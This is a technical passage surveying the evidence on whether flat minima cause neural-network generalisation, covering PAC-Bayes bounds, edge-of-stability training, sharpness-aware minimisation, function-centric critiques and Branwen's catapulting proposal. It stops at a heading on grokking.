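A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the test loss that holds with high probability over the choice of training data. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives a typical version:

test loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

Here m is the number of training examples, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Q is a probability distribution over networks. A common choice is the trained weights w plus random noise with standard deviation σ on each weight. P is another distribution, which one must choose without looking at the training data, for example the same noise around the starting weights w0. The KL divergence measures how much Q differs from P. With these choices, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows, it is

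KL = ‖w − w0‖² / (2σ²)

Flatness directly lowers the first term, the training loss of Q. This is the loss of the trained network plus the average rise caused by the noise, which is roughly σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. Flatness can also lower the second term indirectly, because a flat minimum allows a larger σ before the loss rises much, and a larger σ reduces the KL divergence.

Suppose two networks both have zero training loss on 50,000 examples and both lie at distance 10 from their starting weights. With δ = 0.05, the values of σ that give the lowest bounds are:

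| Hessian trace | Best σ | Average rise in loss | Second term | Bound on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

The flatter network has a meaningful guarantee. The other has none, because a loss that lies between 0 and 1 is always below 1.19.

The relevant measure of flatness here is the average rise in loss, or expected sharpness, not the largest eigenvalue. The distance from the starting weights also matters, since doubling it quadruples the KL divergence. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore recommend considering expected sharpness and the KL divergence together. Doing so partly answers the rescaling objection, because rescaling that makes a minimum sharper usually also changes its distance from the starting weights.

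Older bounds on the error rate of large networks were usually above 1 and so guaranteed nothing. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained bounds below 1 for networks with millions of weights and at least ten times fewer training examples than weights. They started from the solution SGD reached and searched for a large surrounding region with low average training error. Their success shows that such regions exist around some trained networks.

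The guarantee applies to networks with random noise in their weights, not to the single network someone would deploy. It is also only an upper limit on test loss, so the sharper network in the table might have an excellent test loss despite its useless bound. PAC-Bayes therefore explains why flat solutions should generalise well, but it doesn't show that sharp ones generalise badly.

### Why training would end at flat minima

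Broad basins occupy far more of weight space than narrow ones, so a training run that starts at a random point and moves to a nearby solution should usually end in a broad one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, however, wrote that ordinary gradient descent "runs away from" flat regions, which is why they built a special algorithm.

A more exact reason is that gradient descent with step size η can't settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is above 2/η, as the bowl example showed. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 even a tiny offset from the minimum grows by half at every step.

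In the two-weight network with loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)², the weights move to a flatter minimum instead. Training starts at (5, 0.202) with η = 0.1, right beside a minimum whose largest eigenvalue is about 25. The loss is 0.00005 at first, but the weights jump back and forth across the minimum by growing amounts until the loss exceeds 8. After about 20 steps the jumps shrink, and the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the largest eigenvalue is about 12.8.

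Swings across a valley push the weights towards flatter regions. For example, a valley can have loss ½·a(v)·u², where u is the position across the valley, v is the position along it, and a(v) is the curvature at v. At the bottom, u is zero and the loss does not depend on v. Away from the bottom, the gradient along the valley is ½·a′(v)·u², so gradient descent moves v towards lower curvature. Larger swings make this push stronger.

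Minibatch noise can add a stricter condition. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) describes a result for SGD with random noise added to the labels. If training converges, then under suitable assumptions the trace of the Hessian, not just its largest eigenvalue, is below a constant times 1/η.

### The edge of stability

Real networks tend to train at the 2/η limit. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) summarise 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, who ran gradient descent with a fixed step size η on many architectures and datasets. At first the loss fell at every step while the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose. Once the eigenvalue reached about 2/η, it hovered there while the loss kept falling, but unevenly. Researchers call this second phase the edge of stability.

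Larger steps therefore lead to flatter solutions. Sharpness would hover near 20 in a run with η = 0.1 and near 40 in one with η = 0.05. But in the first phase, the weights move towards sharper regions until the step size prevents them from going further. This goes against the simplest version of the volume argument, in which the weights drift into the flattest region available.

Galli and colleagues tested how far this flattening can go. Their algorithm doubles or halves the step size until it is about as large as a convergence condition allows. They trained six types of image network on four datasets, using 5,000 training images each time. The product of step size and sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) was often above 2 from the start, and in many runs sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes.

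If a network is trained with mean squared error and its last layer has a bias (a constant added to each output), its sharpness provably cannot fall below 2/K, where K is the number of outputs. Each bias affects only one output, and the loss averages the squared errors over all K outputs, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to any bias is always 2/K. Sharpness is the largest second derivative in any direction, so it must be at least 2/K. With ten classes, this limit is 0.2.

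Runs that reached this minimum early were no more accurate than random guessing, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the neurons produced outputs near zero. The points these runs reached were also saddles, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Other runs stayed slightly above 2/K and often reached low training loss and high test accuracy. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below K, the failing runs succeeded.

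This result is consistent with the claim that flat minima generalise better, because that claim concerns solutions that fit the training data, and the flattest points here did not. The result does rule out the idea that lower sharpness is better at every stage of training. Galli and colleagues caution that 5,000 images are too few to determine how their methods compare on test accuracy.

### When the step-size limit improves generalisation

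Moving from (5, 0.2) to (3.57, 0.28) doesn't change the function the two-weight network computes. The limit can improve generalisation only if it excludes functions that overfit, and Wu and colleagues describe settings where it does.

One is fitting a curve with a single input, a layer of rectifier units and squared error. In their demonstration, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons learned from 30 noisy points. Larger steps produced curves with fewer straight pieces, and smaller steps produced curves that followed the noise. The theory explains why. If the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, then

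∫ |f″(x)| · g(x) dx

has an upper limit, which falls as η grows. Here f is the learned curve, f″ measures how much it bends, and g gives more weight to the middle of the data than to its edges. A curve that passes through every noisy point has to bend a lot, so it is too sharp for gradient descent to settle on unless the steps are extremely small. Away from the edges of the data, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of examples. With 32 times as much data, that limit falls to a quarter.

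Another result concerns matrix sensing, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 1, two lists of 100 numbers determine it. Wu and colleagues describe a theorem for two-layer linear networks with many more weights than necessary. If the measurements are random, the zero-loss solutions with the lowest Hessian trace recover the matrix exactly with high probability. The number of measurements needed grows in proportion to rank times width, which is 100 here, rather than to the number of entries. The theorem covers only the flattest solutions, not every solution that satisfies the 2/η limit.

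These guarantees weaken in settings closer to ordinary deep learning. Classifiers usually train with a logistic or cross-entropy loss, whose curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p) for two classes, where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a network that confidently memorises noisy labels can be arbitrarily flat. When inputs have many dimensions, a neuron can single out one example at the edge of the data, so stable networks may need far more data to generalise. Depth can also reverse the benefit. In a simplified linear network where the layers multiply entry by entry, the flattest solutions recover a sparse signal exactly with two layers but do poorly with many. Weight decay, data augmentation and architectural changes can help, but the improvement is then not due to flatness alone.

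### Discarding information about the inputs

Hebbar (2022) proposes in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post on an AI safety forum, that networks have flat basins mainly because they discard information that distinguishes their training inputs.

The argument uses the gradient of the network's output on each training example, which describes how that output responds to each weight. If these gradients are linearly independent, each example removes one flat direction, as in Cooper's theorem, but if some are combinations of others, more flat directions can remain. When the network fits the data exactly under squared error, the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues equals the number of linearly independent gradients.

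Discarding information makes the gradients of different inputs overlap. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients are identical for every weight after that layer and can differ only for earlier weights. If a rectifier outputs zero for both inputs, the gradients of the weights that feed into it are also zero for both.

Suppose a network has three weights, w1, w2 and c, and its output is w2·max(0, w1·x) + c. Its training inputs are −1 and −2, and the correct answer for both is 5. If w1 is positive, the hidden unit outputs zero for both inputs, so the network outputs c for both. Setting c = 5 fits the data, and small changes to w1 and w2 don't affect the fit, which gives two flat directions. If w1 is negative, the hidden unit's output differs between the two inputs, so the network can fit both only if w2 = 0 and c = 5. Only w1 can then change without affecting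 the fit, so there is one flat direction.

This example also shows a problem with inferring generalisation from flatness. Suppose the correct answer is 5 for every input. The solution with one flat direction gets positive inputs right, because its hidden unit outputs zero there. The flatter solution outputs 5 + w1·w2·x for those inputs, which can be far from 5 because the training data doesn't constrain w2. A direction can be flat because the network has learned a simple rule, or only because that weight doesn't affect the output on any training example.

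In Hebbar's own experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four examples, neither the number of flat directions nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. Larger networks were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions, but they were more consistent in how they generalised. One possible reason is that the flattest solution sets are individually large but so rare that most of the volume lies elsewhere. Hebbar calls the number of solution sets the most important factor that the post neglects.

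In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes that he has seen some evidence that SGD favours larger basins but does not find it conclusive. Another commenter warns that the argument may be close to circular. If losing information just means the outputs stop responding to changes in some directions, saying it causes flat directions adds little. The proposal would be stronger if researchers could measure information loss separately and use it to predict flatness.

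### Evidence from trained networks

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from work on batch size. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Deng and Pang, 2026) summarises the main finding, made by Keskar and colleagues in 2017, that larger batches increased both sharpness and generalisation error. This matches the theory, since training with larger batches is less noisy and so less likely to move the weights out of sharp regions. But changing the batch size also affects other aspects of training, so the finding does not isolate the effect of sharpness.

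In the same year, Jastrzebski and colleagues linked sharpness to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, rather than to batch size alone. Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the same kind of sharpness could distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, so they should be sharper if the measure tracks generalisation. They were sharper among larger networks, but less sharp among smaller ones. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that this measure does not capture generalisation, and argued for expected sharpness within the PAC-Bayes framework instead.

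Jiang and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained thousands of networks with different settings and checked how well dozens of measures ranked them by generalisation. Measures based on sharpness and PAC-Bayes were among the best. One of the simplest is 1/σ², where σ is the amount of random noise a network can tolerate in its weights.

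This remains some of the strongest correlational evidence that flat minima generalise better, but a measure that ranks one collection of networks well may fail on another. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. Even a reliable ranking would not show whether flatness improves generalisation or only accompanies it. To find out, researchers have to change flatness directly and measure the effect on generalisation.

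### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the theory into a training method. Each step of SAM, with ρ as the distance within which it lowers the worst loss, has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w, using a minibatch.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖. This approximates the worst nearby point.
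3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

On a bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) is (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves uphill to about (0.15, 0.1005), where the gradient is about (15, 0.1). It uses this second gradient for its update, so it pushes about 50% harder than gradient descent along the steep direction and almost equally hard along the shallow one.

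In the curved valley from earlier, SAM's uphill move has the same effect as the swings at the edge of stability. It displaces the weights across the valley by about ρ, so the second gradient includes a push of about ½·a′(v)·ρ² towards lower curvature. SAM can therefore flatten a solution even when the step size is too small to cause instability. It computes a second gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

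Foret and colleagues justify sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with a PAC-Bayes bound, and they reported that it lowered test error on standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Galli and colleagues, despite their own results with extremely flat points, think SAM's success suggests that flatter minima may be preferable on average. Training the same architecture on the same data with and without SAM is closer to an intervention than a correlation is. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because SAM also changes every gradient and therefore the whole path of training.

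Deng and Pang studied how SAM's settings affect the flatness it produces. For minima that fit the training data exactly and at which SAM is stable, they derive

largest eigenvalue ≤ ∛(b·Γ / (2·ρ·η²))

where b is the batch size, η is the learning rate and Γ is an upper limit on the average size of the gradient. If Γ stays fixed, doubling ρ lowers the limit by about 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by about 37%. The derivation assumes squared loss and treats the network as linear near the minimum, so ρ has to be small.

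Deng and Pang then trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, half ResNet-18 and half VGG-19, using five batch sizes and five learning rates. As predicted, the largest eigenvalue was generally smaller when ρ was larger, but test accuracy did not keep improving and could fall when ρ became too large. They attribute this to the method's approximations, which fail when the uphill move is too long. Their variant adjusts ρ during training according to the measured approximation error, and reached lower eigenvalues than SAM with a fixed ρ.

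Another variant, Adaptive SAM (Kwon et al., 2021), addresses the rescaling problem by scaling the uphill move to the size of each weight. In the two-weight network, changing each weight by 10% has the same effect on the output at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

The evidence for SAM is strongest in image classification, where networks see the same examples many times and can memorise them. Some studies have reported only limited benefits for GPT-style language models that see each training example once. The flat-minima view can explain this difference, because when every example is new, the training loss is already close to the test loss and flatness has almost no generalisation gap to reduce. Flatness could still matter when developers repeat data or fine-tune a model on a small dataset.

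## The case that flatness is a by-product of the function learned

Critics of the flatness explanation hold that the function a network computes determines how well it generalises and also shapes the loss landscape around its weights. On this view, flatness and good generalisation can appear together without one causing the other, and a network may need a sharper minimum to represent a better function. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue for this position, which they call function-centric.

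### Sharpness without memorisation

Researchers often treat a sharp minimum as a sign that a network has memorised its data. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by training a small network to tell which of two concentric circles each of 100 points lies on. They first reproduced a 2020 result from Huang and colleagues. As they randomised more of the labels and trained until the network fitted them all, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness both rose (higher values mean sharper minima), and test accuracy generally fell.

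They then kept the true labels and moved the circles closer together. They trained 100 networks at each of ten sizes of the inner circle, from 0 to 0.9 times the size of the outer one. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet both measures rose as the gap narrowed. The values stayed well below those for random labels, especially for relative flatness.

A model with one weight and one offset shows why a narrow gap between two circles of points can raise sharpness. Suppose the model sees only a point's distance r from the centre and outputs w·r − c, which should be 5 on the outer circle and −5 on the inner one. This requires w = 20 and c = 15 if the radii are 1 and 0.5, but w = 100 and c = 95 if they are 1 and 0.9. Raising w by 1% changes the output on the outer circle by 0.2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Both models classify every point correctly,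 but the second is more sensitive to the same relative change in w.

The experiment shows that a sharp minimum does not imply memorisation. It is weaker evidence about how flatness relates to generalisation on a single task, because each gap width is a different dataset. All the networks also trained for 300 passes over the data, so those with a narrow gap may have ended with a higher training loss, which can itself raise sharpness.

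Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks to imitate standard test functions of two variables, including Sphere, x² + y², and Rosenbrock, which has a narrow curved valley. The networks imitating Rosenbrock were sharper than those imitating Sphere, even when training stopped at the same loss of 300. This comparison is weak because the functions have very different scales. On inputs between −3.5 and 3.5, Sphere never exceeds 24.5, while Rosenbrock reaches about 24,800. A network that outputs zero everywhere has an average squared error of about 93 on Sphere, so a network can get below 300 on Sphere without learning anything.

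### Sharper networks that generalise better

The main experiments use image classifiers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks with no regularisation (the baseline), and then with weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) or SAM. They also combined SAM with each of the other two. Each method had ten runs, with starting weights and data order matched across methods. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

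| Training method | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap, in points | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

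The baseline networks were the flattest and the least accurate. Networks trained with augmentation and SAM were almost 19 points more accurate, although their relative flatness value was about 144 times higher, meaning they were sharper. Their accuracy on corrupted images was also higher, at 71.4% against 58.6% for the baseline, and pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9% of test images instead of 28.2%.

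Augmentation had a similar effect in two other settings. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0% to 72.4% and its Fisher-Rao norm from 0.22 to 22.8. In a small language model that classified names by country, it raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.8% and the norm from 0.044 to 0.77.

But sharper networks were not always better, and some flatter ones improved on the baseline:

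| Network and dataset | Added to the baseline | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.01 | Weight decay | 86.5% to 83.6% | 0.004 to 5.12 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | SAM | 61.0% to 60.0% | 0.22 to 1.58 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | SAM | 57.5% to 56.1% | 0.16 to 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SAM with ρ = 0.0025 | 72.0% to 73.3% | 0.032 to 0.023 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | SAM | 50.3% to 53.7% | 0.48 to 0.43 |

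The networks became sharper and less accurate in the first three rows, and flatter and more accurate in the last two. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no level of sharpness is best across tasks and architectures, and they say the causal relationship between training method, function and geometry remains unresolved.

SAM, a method designed to flatten networks, often made them sharper by the measures Mason-Williams and colleagues used. They explain that SAM lowers the worst loss close to the current weights, which doesn't guarantee low values on other measures. Two of their measures, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, depend on the size of the weights. The third, the average rise in loss, uses random directions and a much shorter distance than SAM does. SAM may therefore have lowered the worst-case rise in loss in the same networks that were sharper by these measures.

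### Confidence can look like flatness

Differences in training loss may explain part of these results. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that sharpness under cross-entropy loss keeps falling towards zero after a network has classified every training example correctly. The network can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger, and the curvature of the loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. This affects even sharpness measures that do not change when layers are rescaled against each other. By the p(1 − p) formula for two classes, raising the predicted probability of the correct class from 0.999 to 0.9999 cuts the curvature to about a tenth, although training accuracy is perfect in both cases.

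The augmented networks above fitted their training data less closely than the baseline did. Adding the generalisation gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 100% for the baseline, 99% with augmentation, 98% with augmentation and SAM, and only about 74% for the vision transformer with augmentation. In a test of different SAM radii, the sharpest networks had fitted about 65% of their training data, and their test accuracy was 62.9%, worse than the baseline. Networks that fit their training data this poorly are sharp minima only in a loose sense.

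The comparison between the baseline and ordinary SAM avoids some of this problem, because both fitted essentially all their training data. The SAM networks were 7 points more accurate, with a relative flatness value about twice as high and a Fisher-Rao norm about three times as high. But a small difference in confidence could produce differences of that size in the two measures. A better test would compare networks at the same training loss, or adjust for the scale of their outputs.

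Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels and got very similar training losses, all close to 0.0001. The Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.031 with no random labels to 283 with all labels random, while relative flatness rose only from 33.7 to 47.1. They take this as evidence that more complex functions have sharper minima.

However, they calculated these values using the original labels, which a network trained on random labels mostly gets wrong. The Fisher-Rao norm depends on those labels, so the errors probably account for most of its 9,000-fold increase. Relative flatness in the last layer avoids this problem because the last layer's curvature under cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities, not the labels, so its 40% increase is a better guide to how much sharper the networks became.

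### How pooling runs can reverse a correlation

A correlation between sharpness and generalisation can change sign when researchers combine networks trained in different ways. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two learning rates and two batch sizes, which gives these averages:

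| Batch size and learning rate | Baseline: relative flatness | Baseline: gap | Augmentation and SAM: relative flatness | Augmentation and SAM: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 34.6 | 28.05 | 4,971 | 6.86 |
| 128, 0.001 | 27.9 | 23.33 | 7,533 | 6.87 |
| 256, 0.01 | 16.6 | 16.20 | 1,173 | 6.92 |
| 128, 0.01 | 8.8 | 15.03 | 2,354 | 6.68 |

Among the baselines, flatter networks always had smaller gaps. Kendall's rank correlation measures this relationship by scoring each pair of settings +1 if the sharper one has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, then averaging the scores. The correlation is +1 for the four baseline settings and 0 for the four settings with augmentation and SAM. For all eight together it is −0.36, so sharper networks seem to generalise better when the settings are pooled.

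The sign changes because augmentation and SAM together raise relative flatness and shrink the gap, and these differences between groups outweigh the pattern among the baselines. The pooled data therefore do not show that sharpness helps. The baselines alone do not show that flatness helps either, because learning rate and batch size varied among them, and both can affect generalisation without acting through flatness.

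*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) found that larger batches produced larger top Hessian eigenvalues in DenseNets (another type of image network) trained on CIFAR-100 without regularisation, as the flat-minima account predicts. But regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than unregularised ones and still generalised better.

### Lower curvature without better accuracy

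If a low top Hessian eigenvalue causes good generalisation, lowering it should help whichever method is used. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested several methods in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They trained each VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy, so that all the networks fit the training data about equally well.

With batches of 100 images, higher learning rates lowered the eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, higher learning rates still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to the 2/η limit, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Small-batch networks were also much more accurate than some large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues. This rules out the idea that flatness helps only once the eigenvalue is low enough.

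Kaur and colleagues then changed batch size and learning rate together, keeping their ratio fixed. For example, a batch of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 has the same ratio as a batch of 500 with a learning rate of 0.025. The larger learning rate gave a smaller eigenvalue, but test accuracy hardly changed.

SAM improved accuracy and lowered the eigenvalue with small batches. With large batches it still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. Very high rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the eigenvalue and hurt accuracy. Batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each minibatch, improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

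Dinh and colleagues made networks sharper by artificially rescaling their weights, so one could argue that training never reaches such solutions. That objection does not apply to Kaur and colleagues' results on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, because ordinary training produced all their networks. Their results do not show whether another measure of flatness would predict generalization better.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such a measure, adaptive sharpness, on larger networks. Like Adaptive SAM, it avoids the rescaling problem by scaling perturbations to the size of each weight. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, because changing either would change the loss landscape. One group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth (randomly skipping layers during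 training). In this group, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, whether or not they normalised the outputs to remove the effect of confidence.

They also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and BERT, a language model. Across their experiments, sharpness correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings could correlate with better or worse generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data that differed systematically from the training data.

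These results suggest that sensitivity to rescaling wasn't the only reason the older measures failed. They don't rule out a relationship among networks trained in similar ways, because the 56 transformers differed in several kinds of regularisation, and pooling them could have hidden correlations within smaller groups.

### Flat networks that fail and random ones that succeed

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization*, used proofs and experiments on two-layer ReLU networks to examine whether the flattest solutions must generalise. The answer depended on the data and the architecture. In some cases, flatness provably implied generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks failed to generalise, and sharpness-minimising training found networks that also failed. In a third group of cases, some of the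 flattest networks failed to generalise, but sharpness-minimising training still found networks that did.

If, as in this last outcome, equally flat solutions can generalise well or badly and training finds the good ones, something besides flatness must be selecting them. SAM's success alone therefore does not show that flatness causes good generalisation. Flatness can still help, since the work's first group of cases includes proofs that it can guarantee generalisation.

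Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, fitted networks without gradient descent. One of their methods drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. On small training sets, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Minibatch noise and the 2/η limit played no part in selecting them, so neither is necessary for generalisation, at least at this scale.

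However, random guessing finds solutions in proportion to their volume in weight space, so the result fits the argument that broad basins contain good solutions, even though it weakens the argument that gradient descent has to favor them. The result is also hard to extend to larger training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of 50 two-class examples right, fitting them all would take about 10^15 guesses on average.

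### When sharpness still predicts generalisation

Defenders of flatness can accept much of this evidence, because their theorems hold only under certain conditions. For example, Petzka and colleagues' bound for relative flatness depends on how far the features can move before the correct label changes. Bringing the two circles together reduces that distance, so one should expect to need a different level of sharpness. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the generalization gap, so a sharp network with no gap does not contradict it.

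Sharpness is also still informative within some groups of networks, as the baselines above show. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds that an upper bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is associated with test performance, and that high bounds tend to occur with distorted decision boundaries.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) provides the broadest recent support. It measures sharpness and complexity separately, whereas Jiang and colleagues had earlier combined them into single scores that tracked generalisation only weakly. It compares pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity. If the two factors explain generalisation, that network should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it has the larger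 gap.

The study measures sharpness with the Hessian trace, adjusted for the size of each weight, and with a large-scale version that adds random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. For complexity, it uses the length of the weight vector or the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples after subtracting each example's average output. The table gives some of the contradiction rates:

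| Networks | Hessian trace and weight length | Large-scale sharpness and weight length | Large-scale sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

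The scale of the perturbation mattered more than whether the study used the trace or the largest eigenvalue. This weakens Mason-Williams and colleagues' case, because their three measures all describe very small changes to the weights, and networks that look sharp at that scale might be flat at a larger one.

The results also support the critics, since the function norm depends only on what the network outputs. Pairing the function norm with the ordinary Hessian trace brought contradictions down to 4.1% for ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, and the rate was the same with the four architectures pooled. Large-scale sharpness lowered both rates by only 2 or 3 percentage points, but it cut the vision transformer's rate from 40.6% to 9.4%.

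Part of the function norm's success may come from the study's definition of the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of test images in a two-class task, and on those images the wrong class's output exceeds the right one's by 5 in the first network and by 20 in the second. The cross-entropy loss on each mistake is then about 5 in the first network and 20 in the second, so the mistakes add about 0.5 and 2 to the average test loss. The second network has larger outputs and a larger gap in loss, although both have the same accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues measure the gap in accuracy, so the two studies can rank the same networks differently.

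## The case that training stops before general representations form

Some researchers suspect that ordinary training leaves networks relying on memorised facts and shortcuts, whereas longer or different training would have produced a general method. The clearest evidence comes from very small networks. In one run, the network fitted its training data within the first 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen examples stayed close to chance until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

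### Branwen's catapulting proposal

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives an ambitious version of this view in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Branwen presents the essay as speculative and reports no experiments. It starts from the observation that language models recall far more text than any person, yet need much more data and make baffling mistakes on simple problems. Branwen suggests that both facts have the same cause: too much memorisation gets in the way of abstraction.

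The argument has four steps:

1. Gradient descent moves to the nearest region of low loss. The network gets there by memorising examples and learning statistical shortcuts, which also work on most benchmark questions.
2. A general algorithm would fit the data equally well. It is simpler, so more settings of the weights implement it and its region is broader, but that region lies further away.
3. Reaching it takes many steps, during which performance on new data barely improves. Developers who stop early, or who drop a training method after poor initial results, never see the benefit.
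4. Very large networks have smoother paths between regions. A high learning rate can push the weights out of the memorising region, and a low one then lets them settle somewhere better. Repeating this cycle is what Branwen calls catapulting.

A learning-rate cycle could dislodge the weights by lowering the 2/η stability limit. Raising the learning rate η from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 40 to 10, so the weights can no longer stay at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is 30. But leaving a sharp minimum doesn't guarantee a better algorithm, since the two-weight network moved to a flatter minimum for the same reason and still computed the same function.

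Branwen suggests training a network with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of text. Developers would filter the text heavily for quality and variety, so that each skill appears in only a few examples. A larger network with less data can memorise more easily, and Branwen accepts that standard settings would lead to overfitting. The proposal relies on high learning rates, perhaps with heavy weight decay, to prevent this, but nobody has shown that it works at such a scale.

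Many of his examples of model failure date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about models in 2026. He wrote that even GPT-4 had not learned true arithmetic, and that users had no straightforward way to make a model work on one hard problem for a long time. Reasoning models, which were new then, have since given users a way to do this. Current models solve mathematics far harder than arithmetic, although correct answers alone don't show whether a model uses a general algorithm. His claim that adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes) remained as powerful as ever describes the situation in 2024.

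### The arithmetic test

Branwen proposes testing the idea on arithmetic, where researchers can generate unlimited problems and check every answer. They would set aside roughly the hardest 0.1%, such as problems that an existing model gets wrong or that have more digits than the training problems. They would then train small models with standard and catapulting schedules and compare how quickly errors on the hard problems fall with more training.

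Such trends often follow a power law, error = c × C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. Branwen's prediction concerns the exponent α, which sets how quickly the error falls. The constant c matters less, because catapulted models might be worse at first. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 for the standard method and 0.2 for catapulting, but catapulting starts with four times the error. The curves cross when C^0.1 = 4, at about a million times the initial computation. A small experiment could detect the steeper slope long before catapulting gave better results.

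A larger exponent on the hard problems would support the training method. To support the explanation as well, researchers would need to find a valid arithmetic algorithm inside the successful network, and evidence from earlier checkpoints that the network moved from approximate rules to that algorithm.

Branwen doesn't say what result would refute his proposal. The most natural candidate is finding no larger exponent on the hard problems after a broad search over learning-rate schedules, with runs continued long after standard training levels off. Since the proposal predicts poor results until late in training, a supporter could always blame failure on stopping too soon, so researchers would have to agree on the schedules and run lengths in advance.

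A test on small image networks would take less compute. Branwen expects that long training with an unusual learning-rate schedule might make even these networks resistant to adversarial examples, a result he says most other theories of adversarial examples do not predict.

### Grokking

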